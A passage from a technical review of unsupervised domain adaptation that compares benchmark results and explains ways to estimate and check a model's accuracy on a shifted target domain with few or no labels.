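| Toxic online comments (accuracy in worst group, %) | 66.6 | – | – | – | 65.7 |
| Star ratings of reviews (accuracy at 10th percentile of reviewers, %) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | – | 53.9 |

Neither alignment method beat the source-only model on any of the six datasets where it applied. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch didn't beat it either, apart from a gain of 0.3 points for Pseudo-Label on toxic comments. Only Noisy Student and SwAV clearly beat it, on tissue patches and land use. Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results, because the same implementations, except CORAL, beat the source-only model on a standard test with photographs as the source and sketches as the target.

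Unequal class proportions probably explain part of DANN's failure on Camelyon17, where tumor is much rarer in the unlabeled target patches than in the source. This would fit Wu and colleagues' experiments, in which alignment did much better when the patches were evenly divided between tumor and normal tissue. SwAV doesn't try to make the two hospitals' distributions equal, so unequal proportions should harm it less.

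On some of the datasets, adaptation also had little room to improve the score. For star ratings, giving the model the true labels of the "unlabeled" reviews raised the score only from 54.2 to 56.4 percent. For land use, by contrast, true labels raised it from 34.8 to 58.7 percent, so the images contained much useful information that no method extracted without labels. The camera-trap photos were a harder test because the unlabeled ones came from extra cameras, not the target cameras.

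### Later gains on the same datasets

Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Make the U in UDA Matter*, did better with a method called ICON. It clusters the target cases without using source labels, then trains a classifier to agree with both the source classes and the target clusters. Suppose the source contains dark 0s and light 1s, while color and shape are unrelated in the target. If the target clusters follow shape, a classifier that relies on color will split those clusters, and training will push the classifier toward shape.

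ICON beat the source-only model by 11.8 points on tissue patches, 5.1 on land use, and 2.3 or less on the other datasets, with no gain on molecules. Most of the gain on tissue patches came from pretraining. ICON started there from a network pretrained with SwAV, which reached 91.4 percent on its own, and raised this to 93.8 percent. Yue and colleagues report that the source-only model outperformed the other recent adaptation methods they tried on these datasets.

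ICON assumes that each class forms its own cluster in the target data, and it needs to know the number of classes. On VisDA-2017, a dataset of synthetic and real object images, it reached 87.4 percent accuracy with the right number of clusters. Accuracy fell to 78.6 percent with twice as many clusters and to 76.2 percent with half as many. FixMatch, the method ICON builds on, reached about the same accuracy as the latter, at 76.6 percent. The clusters can also follow the wrong feature. If tissue patches cluster by stain rather than by tumor, ICON will learn to rely on the stain.

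### Simulated shifts of a known kind

With real data, we can usually only guess which assumption holds. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) therefore included simulated data in *SKADA-Bench*, with two covariates and a shift they chose. The table gives target accuracies in percent for a few of the 20 methods that don't train a neural network. In the last column, the target is the source reflected across a diagonal.

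| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Shift in $P(X\mid Y)$ | Mirrored target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 88 | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| Density-ratio weights | 88 | 86 | 66 | 19 |
| CORAL | 74 | 70 | 76 | 18 |
| Optimal transport | 72 | 57 | 82 | 2 |
| Trained on target labels | 92 | 93 | 82 | 98 |

Optimal transport did as well as training on target labels when only the appearance of the classes changed, but it lost 28 points when the class proportions changed. On the mirrored target, it matched almost every case with the wrong class. Weighting was safe but hardly helped, because the classifier was flexible enough to fit the source well without it. Weighting did help a linear classifier under covariate shift.

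The results on eight real datasets were also mixed. On newsgroup posts, one transport method raised accuracy from the source-only model's 59 percent to 97 percent. On Amazon reviews, where the class proportions differ between domains, another transport method lowered it from 70 to 62 percent. The simplest transformations, CORAL and a linear form of optimal transport, were the safest and never scored below the source-only model on the real data. Linear transport raised accuracy on brain signals from 55 to 61 percent. A linear transformation has less freedom to rearrange the classes than a neural network does, which may be why CORAL was safer here than in WILDS.

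### What pretraining changes

A good pretrained network may remove much of the difference between domains before adaptation. In the scanner example with a blank area, alignment helped by finding the feature $X_1 - X_2$, which cancels the new scanner's offset. If a pretrained network already computes that feature, a source-only model will use it and alignment has nothing left to correct. In a large controlled comparison, *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) found that the benefits of adaptation shrank as the underlying networks improved.

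*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) compares source-only training with a strong self-training method for classifying every pixel in street scenes. Both methods start from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and the target is the Cityscapes photographs. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent.

| Labeled source data | Source-only | Adapted | Difference |
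|---|---|---|---|
| One video game | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| Three synthetic datasets, one of them different | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| One set of real photographs | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three sets of real photographs | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Training on all the Cityscapes labels gave about 85 percent. Adaptation helped most when the source was narrow and made little difference when it was varied and real. Adding more unlabeled target photographs didn't help either.

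The two rows with three synthetic datasets are the best argument for adaptation here. Replacing one dataset with another lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points but the adapted model's by only 0.7. Someone without target labels can't tell which mixture is better, so adaptation is useful because it reduces the effect of a bad choice. A small number of labels also helped. With three real source datasets and 186 labeled Cityscapes images, the adapted model reached 84.7 percent, the same as with all the labels. Source-only training followed by training on the same 186 images reached 83.5 percent.

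*Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* reports that current methods for adapting CLIP rely so heavily on CLIP's own pseudo-labels that their accuracy on a given target is similar whatever the source. Still, *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports that its method, DIFO++, which combines CLIP with a model trained on the source, beat CLIP alone on every task in the comparison. The method's own developers ran that comparison, so independent tests would be more convincing.

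Pretraining doesn't solve concept shift. A pretrained network may separate mild from severe tumors perfectly in both hospitals, but some predictions will still be wrong if the target hospital uses a different grading scale.

### Sentiment transfer with frozen networks

Many studies retrain the whole network during adaptation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the adaptation method from changes in the pretrained features. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (Tran, Lahni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by freezing several pretrained language models and training only a small network on top, using about 72,000 labeled consumer reviews. The task was to classify sentences as positive or negative in two target domains, movie reviews and financial news.

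Source-only training gave macro F1 scores of 86 to 93 percent on movie reviews, and no adaptation method raised any of them by more than 0.3 points. The results were different on financial news. The table gives macro F1 in percent for two general models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and for FinBERT, a smaller model pretrained on financial text. Contrastive training pulls source cases of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, but it doesn't align the domains.

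| Training of the small network | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 30.9 | 63.2 | 90.2 |
| DANN | 38.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| MMD | 44.2 | 72.8 | 92.3 |
| DANN and MMD | 63.7 | 66.5 | 89.1 |
| Contrastive | 54.9 | 61.3 | 97.8 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the pretrained model doesn't cover the target domain, but that DANN can do harm when the model already covers it. They explain the FinBERT result by arguing that DANN removes the finance-specific features that make the model useful in that domain. This is plausible, since DANN removes whatever reveals the domain.

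The evidence is thin, though. These results come from a single run, and the financial test set has only 93 sentences, so DANN's apparent damage to FinBERT amounts to about ten sentences. The largest gain, from 30.9 to 63.7 percent, starts from a baseline worse than always answering "positive", which would score about 38 percent.

A third general model, with 8 billion parameters, scored only 42 percent on financial news without adaptation, and none of the methods in the table helped. Yet it reached 94 percent when the researchers adapted it to movie reviews first and then to financial news with all three methods. Its frozen features must therefore have contained the necessary information, so poor coverage of finance can't be the whole reason for its low score.

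The test sentences may also have appeared in the pretrained models' training data, as Tran and colleagues warn. This is a particular concern for FinBERT, whose developer also used this financial dataset to train a sentiment classifier.

### When the target lacks important covariates

*MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) used records of mass shootings in the United States. The task was to predict an incident's severity, in four classes defined by number of victims, from covariates such as the type of place and the perpetrator's age. In the hardest test, the source was three databases with 806 incidents and the target was the Gun Violence Archive, with 6,162. The archive lacks five of the covariates, and its highest severity class contains only 2 or 11 incidents, depending on how the classes are defined.

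The source-only model, a set of decision trees, found none of these incidents, and CORAL and importance weighting also found none. DANN had an average recall of 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 47 percent), so it seems to have kept some signal that the other methods lost.

DANN's precision was only 0.19 percent. If there are 11 incidents to find, the reported averages correspond to about 3 correct detections among roughly 1,600 flagged incidents. Flagging that many at random, about a quarter of the archive, would also find about 3. This is a rough check because the reported figures are averages over several settings. The comparison is also uneven because DANN used a neural network and the baselines did not include an unadapted one.

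The study is more convincing about why the models failed. When Sharma and Sharma hid the same five covariates in all the databases, recall on each of the other three also fell to zero. Correcting the predictions with the archive's true class proportions didn't help, since no adaptation method can recover information missing from the target records.

### Single-cell biology

Biologists often align data when they combine single-cell measurements of gene activity from several laboratories. Equipment and sample handling affect the readings, so cells of the same type can look different in each laboratory. Alignment is meant to remove these differences, but it can also remove real biological ones.

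Suppose one laboratory measures a gene's average activity as 5 in healthy tissue, and another measures it as 8 in diseased tissue. The equipment might account for 1 unit of the difference and the disease for 2, or the reverse. Matching the averages removes all 3 units in either case. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't separate the two effects, but measuring healthy tissue in the second laboratory would.

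In 2022, Malte Luecken and colleagues compared 68 combinations of alignment methods and preprocessing steps on 13 tasks with more than 1.2 million cells. They scored the removal of laboratory differences separately from the preservation of biological ones. Separate scores are essential because a method that mixed all cells together at random would remove the laboratory differences perfectly. Scaling the genes beforehand, a common preprocessing step, shifted methods toward removing more laboratory differences but preserving fewer biological ones. Such scores are harder to obtain for a new disease state that nobody has labeled, and alignment is most likely to erase this kind of biological difference.

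### Results by type of shift

The results look more consistent when sorted by type of shift, although researchers have to infer the type for most real datasets. Concept shift is likely in star ratings, for example, because two reviewers may describe a product in the same words but one gives it five stars and the other four.

| Likely type of shift | Example | Result compared with source-only | Basis for the type |
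|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the classes | Simulated data | Optimal transport +16 points | Known |
| Class proportions | Simulated data | Optimal transport −28 points | Known |
| Mostly appearance | Synthetic to real street scenes | Self-training +1.8 to +8.0 points | Inferred from how the images originated |
| Appearance and class proportions | Tissue patches | DANN −13.6 points, SwAV +9.4 points | Proportions known, change in staining inferred |
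| Concept shift between reviewers | Star ratings | From −1.9 points (Pseudo-Label) to +0.5 points (ICON) | Inferred |
| Missing covariates | Mass-shooting records | No usable gain | Visible in the records |

### Why published gains can mislead

Many published gains depend on target labels that a real user wouldn't have. Lalou and colleagues found that some methods lost up to 10 percent accuracy when they had to choose their settings without target labels. Even a method with no true effect can look good if researchers tune it on the target. If its measured accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, we should expect the best of 20 settings to show an apparent gain of about 3.7 points.

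Sagawa and colleagues avoided tuning on the target, but they needed labeled data from another domain outside the training set, which a user with a single labeled source doesn't have. Lalou and colleagues didn't use target labels to choose settings, but they used target accuracy to pick the best selection rule for each method, so their results are probably slightly optimistic too.

Some benchmarks also use the same target cases for adaptation and testing. Yue and colleagues point out that this is standard in older benchmarks such as Office-Home and VisDA-2017, and Tran and colleagues did it too. This is a reasonable test for a hospital that wants to classify a fixed archive of scans, but a weaker one if the hospital wants to use the adapted model on next year's patients.

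A benchmark with the same class proportions in both domains also can't be used to test how well alignment works when the proportions differ, however large its test set is. Half of the Camelyon17 test patches contain tumor, but in routine use the share might be 5 percent. If we perfectly aligned an evenly divided source with such a target, the source and target errors would add up to at least 45 percentage points. In object detection, Deshmukh and colleagues warn that alignment which ignores the classes can cause negative transfer if, for instance, pedestrians are more common in one city than in another.

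## Detecting and limiting failure with few or no target labels

A hospital with only unlabeled scans can't measure a model's target accuracy, but there are several methods for estimating it from the scans alone. Worlds A and B and the impossibility theorems showed that no such method can work for every shift, so each one depends on an assumption about the shift.

### Confidence above a threshold

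The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy on target cases is its average confidence on them, but this is too high if the model is overconfident. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses source labels to correct for this. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source cases above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of target cases above the same threshold is the estimate of target accuracy.

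Suppose a model is right about 90 percent of source cases. The threshold is set at 0.7 because 10 percent of source cases, the same share the model gets wrong, have a confidence below that. If 25 percent of target cases fall below the threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 75 percent. Garg and colleagues reported that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and other datasets.

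The method assumes that low-confidence cases become more common when errors do. This assumption fails for the scanner that adds 3 to every reading. Only readings within about 0.1 of the decision boundary fall below the confidence threshold, and the new readings cluster around 2 and 4, far from the boundary. The method therefore estimates accuracy above 99.9 percent, but the model is right only half the time. The method is also useless after perfect alignment, because confidence then has the same distribution in both domains. The estimate always equals the source accuracy, even if alignment has swapped the classes.

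### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate error is to train the same network twice with different random seeds and measure how often the two copies disagree on unlabeled cases. In 2021, Yiding Jiang and colleagues found that this disagreement rate is often close to the copies' error rate.

To see why, let $p$ be the share of training runs that predict class 1 for a given case. Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, so that cases with share $p$ are in class 1 with probability $p$. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability $p(1-p) + (1-p)p$, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen runs disagree. If all runs agree on 80 percent of cases and split 70 to 30 on the rest, the disagreement and error rates are both $0.2\times 2\times 0.7\times 0.3 = 8.4$ percent.

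Estimating target error from disagreement between runs requires calibration on the target, which often fails under a shift. In world B, where the source relation is reversed, every run still learns to predict $Y=X$. The runs never disagree, so the estimated error is zero, but the true error is 90 percent.

### The line between source and target accuracy

Models that are more accurate on the source are often more accurate on the target. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, but models that did better on the old test set generally also did better on the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* found a nearly linear relation between source and target accuracy on many datasets, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent.

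Fitting such a line normally takes target labels. In 2022, Christina Baek and colleagues found that when accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other tend to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the line can be estimated from unlabeled target data. Suppose one pair agrees on 90 percent of source cases and 75 percent of target cases, and another pair agrees on 94 and 82 percent. Ignoring the transformation, the line rises by 1.75 target points per source point, so a model with 92 percent source accuracy should reach about 78.5 percent on the target.

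However, the accuracies may not follow a line. *Accuracy on the Line* reports only a weak relation between them on Camelyon17. If the target hospital adopts a different grading scale, the networks agree as often as before, so the estimate stays at 78.5 percent even if their accuracy changes.

### Scoring a source before adaptation

Someone with several labeled sources and pretrained networks to choose from would like to know which combination will work best before adapting any of them. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose the Potential Adaptability Score for this purpose. The method passes all cases through a pretrained network and computes the average direction of the features in each source class, called the class centroid. For each target case, it measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) to the nearest centroid, $d_1$, and to the second nearest,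 $d_2$. The score is an average over the $n$ target cases:

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_{2i}-d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}$$

A case at distances 0.4 and 0.5 contributes 0.2 to the score. A high score means most target cases are much closer to one source class than to any other. The method assumes the closest class is the correct one.

Diniz and colleagues compared the score with the average published accuracy of many adaptation methods on four image benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.88 overall, against 0.37 for maximum mean discrepancy and −0.16 for a distance based on a domain classifier. Part of the 0.88 comes from differences between benchmarks, which don't help someone with a single target. For individual targets, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.83.

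The score often picks a good source. For artworks in Office-Home, with ResNet-50, photographs ranked highest and gave an average accuracy of 72.5 percent, compared with about 62 percent for each of the other two sources. But for sketches in DomainNet, with a larger network, paintings ranked just above photographs (0.171 to 0.170), even though their average accuracy was 62.7 percent and that of photographs was 76.3 percent. The score is also meant to show which direction of transfer between two domains is easier, which symmetric distances cannot do. With ResNet-50, it identified the easier direction for four of the six pairs of styles in Office-Home.

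PAS can rank options, but a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed accuracy. In Office-Home, a score of about 0.20 corresponded to 72.5 percent accuracy in one test and 65.2 percent in another. PAS was least reliable on benchmarks such as ImageCLEF, where many photographs show several objects. Such an image can lie close to the centroid for one object while its label refers to another.

### Stable features as a check

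With several labeled sources, it is possible to check a model against a second one that uses only conditionally invariant components. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let $h_{\text{inv}}$ be a classifier whose predictions have the same distribution given the class in source and target, and suppose that the class proportions are also the same. For any other model $h$, let $D_s$ and $D_t$ be the shares of source and target cases on which $h$ and $h_{\text{inv}}$ disagree. Then

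$$R_t(h) \ge R_s(h) + (D_t - D_s) - 2R_s(h_{\text{inv}})$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated without target labels. The bound holds because, in either domain, the error of $h$ differs from its disagreement with $h_{\text{inv}}$ by at most the error of $h_{\text{inv}}$. Under the two conditions, $h_{\text{inv}}$ has the same error in both domains, so the growth in the error of $h$ and the growth in the disagreement differ by at most twice that error. The same argument gives an upper bound, with a plus sign before the last term.

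In the chest X-ray example, a classifier that predicts illness from the cough is wrong 10 percent of the time at both hospitals, so the check's allowance, $2R_s(h_{\text{inv}})$, is 20 percentage points.

| Model to check | Source error | Disagreement with cough, source | Disagreement with cough, target | Limits on target error | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed mark | 20% | 26% | 74% | 48% to 88% | 80% |
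| Shadow | 10% | 18% | 22% | 0% to 34% | 15% |

The check exposes the model that uses the printed mark, which ordinary alignment preferred, and it shows that the shadow is the better choice.

The formula gives wrong answers if the cough isn't stable. Suppose that half of all patients at the target hospital cough, whether or not they are ill. The shadow model then disagrees with the cough classifier on 50 percent of target cases, and the formula gives a target error of at least 22 percent, although the true error is 15 percent. For the printed mark, the lower limit falls from 48 to 24 percent. Wu and colleagues give a version of the theorem for imperfect components, with an extra term that depends on how much the components' distribution given the class differs between domains. We can compare the sources with one another, but measuring this term for the target requires target labels. If the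 class proportions have changed, Wu and colleagues suggest correcting for that first, but the correction relies on the same components.

The check gives a looser limit when the invariant classifier is less accurate. In one simulation, that classifier was right about 82 percent of the time in the source domains, so the allowance was about 36 points and the limit was too loose to expose an aligned model that had flipped the labels. The limits were much tighter when computed only on the cases where the invariant classifier was most confident. In some settings, they put the aligned model's accuracy on those cases below 50 percent.

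On rotated handwritten digits with a reversed white bar, the limit closely matched the true accuracy and identified settings that led alignment to use the bar. The theorem's conditions can't have held exactly, because the invariant classifier's own accuracy fell from 99.4 percent on the sources to 89.1 percent on the target, even though the class proportions were about the same. This is encouraging evidence that the check can work when its conditions hold only roughly, but it comes from one artificial shift.

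### Choosing models and settings without labels

Every adaptation method requires choosing settings, such as the weight on alignment. Importance-weighted validation, which Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues developed in 2007, weights the errors on held-out source cases by the density ratio and picks the settings with the lowest weighted error.

In the scan example, a model errs on 5 percent of sharp scans and 30 percent of blurred ones. Suppose a second model errs on 12 percent of sharp scans and 15 percent of blurred ones. Ordinary validation selects the first model because its source error is 10 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the second. But most target scans are blurred. Weighting the errors to match the target gives 25 percent for the first model and 14.4 percent for the second, so importance-weighted validation correctly selects the second.

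Like importance weighting in general, this procedure assumes covariate shift. Suppose the target hospital's doctors grade blurred scans differently, so that the second model now errs on 40 percent of them while the first still errs on 30 percent. The first model now has the lower target error, 25 percent against 34.4 percent, but the procedure still picks the second because the weighted errors haven't changed. The procedure can't test for covariate shift, because it picks the same model whether or not the assumption holds.

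Other selection rules have the same weakness. Choosing the model with the most confident target predictions assumes that the classes form separate clusters and that each cluster has the right label. Choosing the model with the smallest distance between domains assumes that alignment matches the right classes. Holding out one labeled source as a pretend target is more informative because it measures actual errors under a real shift, but the settings that suit the held-out hospital may not suit the new one.

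### What 50 labels can show

Suppose a vendor claims that a model has an error of 5 percent at the new hospital. The hospital draws 50 scans at random, a pathologist labels them, and the model is wrong about 15. The estimated error is 30 percent, with an approximate 95 percent interval of

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times 0.70}{50}} \approx 0.30 \pm 0.13$$

or about 17 to 43 percent. This rules out the vendor's claim. With a true error of 5 percent, the chance of 15 or more mistakes in 50 cases is less than one in 10 million.

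The calculation requires the scans to be a random sample of the cases on which the hospital will use the model, but it doesn't require covariate shift, label shift or any stable feature. If the pathologist labels only the low-confidence scans, the result applies only to those scans. The interval is wide, and narrowing it to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 labels. If only 5 percent of patients are ill, 50 random scans will include about two or three ill patients, too few to estimate how often the model misses the disease.

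Choosing the better of two models takes fewer labels, because only the cases on which they disagree matter, and unlabeled data are enough to find those. Suppose there are two classes and the models disagree on 20 percent of target cases. We label 30 of these disagreements, chosen at random, and find that the first model is correct on 24 and the second on the other 6. The first model's accuracy is therefore higher by about $0.2\times(24-6)/30 = 12$ percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 6 to 18 points. A random sample of 30 from all target cases would contain only about six disagreements.

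### Choosing among invariant predictors

In the four-covariate example, the source data left eight subsets of covariates that might be invariant, and a few target labels could help choose among them. Kostin and colleagues work out how many labels this takes. Their procedure trains a linear model on the source for each candidate subset, then splits the $n$ target labels into two halves:

1. Train a model on the first half of the target labels alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from this model's, and if none is left, return the target-only model.
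2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average. Discard those whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat until the list stops changing or no candidate passes. The output is the final average in the first case and the candidate closest to it in the second.

Let $k$ be the number of candidates that survive the first step, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in target risk between the best candidate and any other. With high probability, the procedure does as well as the best candidate if

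$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log k}{n}$$

where the sign means "at least a constant times". Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Quadrupling the number of labels halves that quantity but divides the required gap by four.

The result is for linear regression with squared error, bounded data and covariates that aren't nearly redundant. It assumes so much source data that errors in fitting the candidates are negligible. The best candidate's risk must also be close to that of the best linear model for the target. The result also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d\log d$, where $d$ is the number of covariates, which may be a few dozen labels for a small table but is a lot for an image model with thousands of features. When these conditions on the data and $n$ hold, the procedure also protects against negative transfer,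 because its excess error is never more than a constant times $d/n$, the usual rate for training on the target labels alone.

A matching lower bound shows that the gap is necessary. Kostin and colleagues consider two candidates and unlimited source data. If $n$ is below a certain constant divided by $\Delta$, any rule that picks one candidate has a substantial chance of picking the worse one on some problems. Even algorithms that may output any model have a substantial chance of an excess error of at least $\Delta/8$. The proof covers only two candidates, so it remains open whether the factor $\log k$ is necessary.

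In the four-covariate example, the target risks of the source-only model and the best invariant subset differ by $|t^2/9 - 1/6|$, where $t$ is the size of the shift. The gap is 0.83 at $t=3$ and less than 0.01 at $t=1.2$, so telling the two apart takes about 125 times as many labels at $t=1.2$, but choosing the wrong one there barely raises the target risk. Causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift, which is also when a few labels are enough to pick the right predictor.

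### Fine-tuning from several starting points

Target labels can be used to adjust a model as well as to choose one. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) studies this for linear models in which the response causes the covariates. With $d$ covariates and $n \ge d$ target labels, any method that uses only target data has a worst-case excess error of at least order $d/n$. If the shift affects only $r$ directions, source data can determine the rest, and target labels are needed only for those $r$. The excess error is then of order $r/n$, apart from logarithmic factors and errors due to limited source or unlabeled data.

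In the simplest example, the averages of three covariates shift. The aligned model and the best target model differ along a single direction, which we can calculate from the covariates alone. We need the labels only to estimate how far to move in that direction.

The best starting point for fine-tuning depends on the type of shift, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Ha and Chen therefore fine-tune several adapted models, each in its own restricted set of directions, and keep the result with the lowest error on target labels held out for validation. With $M$ sources and $n_{\text{val}}$ validation labels, this selection adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log M/n_{\text{val}}}$. The guarantee holds only if at least one starting point fits the actual shift.

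The simulations cover three kinds of shift, with 100 covariates, 100 target labels for fine-tuning and another 100 for validation. The table gives excess squared error on the target, averaged over 20 runs.

| What shifts | Source-only | Fine-tuned from aligned model | Fine-tuned from source-only model | Fine-tuned from conditionally invariant model | Chosen by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
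| A hidden factor acting in 5 directions | 53.6 | 0.28 | 1.14 | 54.6 | 0.43 |
| A few links between covariates | 1.82 | 1.12 | 0.075 | 1.35 | 0.075 |
| The response's effect, in 4 directions | 17.3 | 1.97 | 2.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

In the first row, fine-tuning from the wrong start was no better than leaving the source-only model alone, and validation avoided that mistake. This is good evidence for having a range of starting points when the type of shift is uncertain. It is weaker evidence of a benefit over target data alone, because the target-only model was ordinary least squares with exactly as many labels as covariates. Least squares is very unstable in that case, and its excess error was in the hundreds or thousands. A target-only model with some regularization would have been a fairer baseline.

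### Reporting a range of errors

Without target labels, reporting how the estimated error depends on the assumption is more honest than reporting a single number. Medicine has long used this approach, called sensitivity analysis. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked whether a hidden trait, rather than smoking itself, could explain why smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. They showed that the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, which made the explanation hard to believe.

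For domain adaptation, the quantity to vary is the size of the concept shift. With two classes, a model's error at any covariate value can change by no more than the change in $P(Y=1\mid X)$ there. The first scan model misclassifies 5 percent of sharp scans and 30 percent of blurred ones, and its estimated target error is 25 percent assuming covariate shift. If $P(Y=1\mid X)$ may change by up to $\delta$ at every value, each error rate can rise or fall by up to $\delta$, though not below zero.

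| Largest change in $P(Y=1\mid X)$ | Range of target error |
|---|---|
| 0 (covariate shift) | 25% |
| 5 points | 20% to 30% |
| 10 points | 16% to 35% |
| 20 points | 8% to 45% |

If the hospital can accept an error of up to 35 percent, it can use the model as long as the change is no more than 10 points. People who know the disease, the scanners and the grading rules can discuss whether a change that small is plausible, but they may still get it wrong. In the heating example, an unrecorded variable changed the probability of a high bill for large houses by 56 points.

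A few labels help set the allowance. Suppose the 50 labeled scans with 15 errors came from this hospital. The interval of 17 to 43 percent includes 25 percent, so the labels are compatible with covariate shift, but also with a concept shift that raises the error by up to 18 points.

### The order of checks

These results suggest starting with easy checks that can rule a model out, then using labels for questions that can't be answered with unlabeled data.

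1. Find out what changed between source and target, and decide which conditional distribution should have stayed the same. Look for target cases unlike anything in the source, since weighted estimates don't cover them.
2. Train a source-only model along with the adapted ones, using the same network and data augmentation. Compare their predictions on target cases and, if there are several labeled sources, compare each model with a classifier built on stable features. A bad result is a reason to drop a model. A good result isn't enough to approve it, because all of these checks can miss a concept shift.
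3. Label a random sample of target cases, even if it is only 50, and measure the error of the source-only and adapted models on it. Don't use this sample for tuning.
4. Use any further labels on cases where the remaining models disagree, or to fine-tune from several starting points. Check the final choice on a fresh random sample if the first one influenced it.
5. If no labels are available, report the range of target error for several sizes of concept shift, and say how large a shift would make the model unacceptable.
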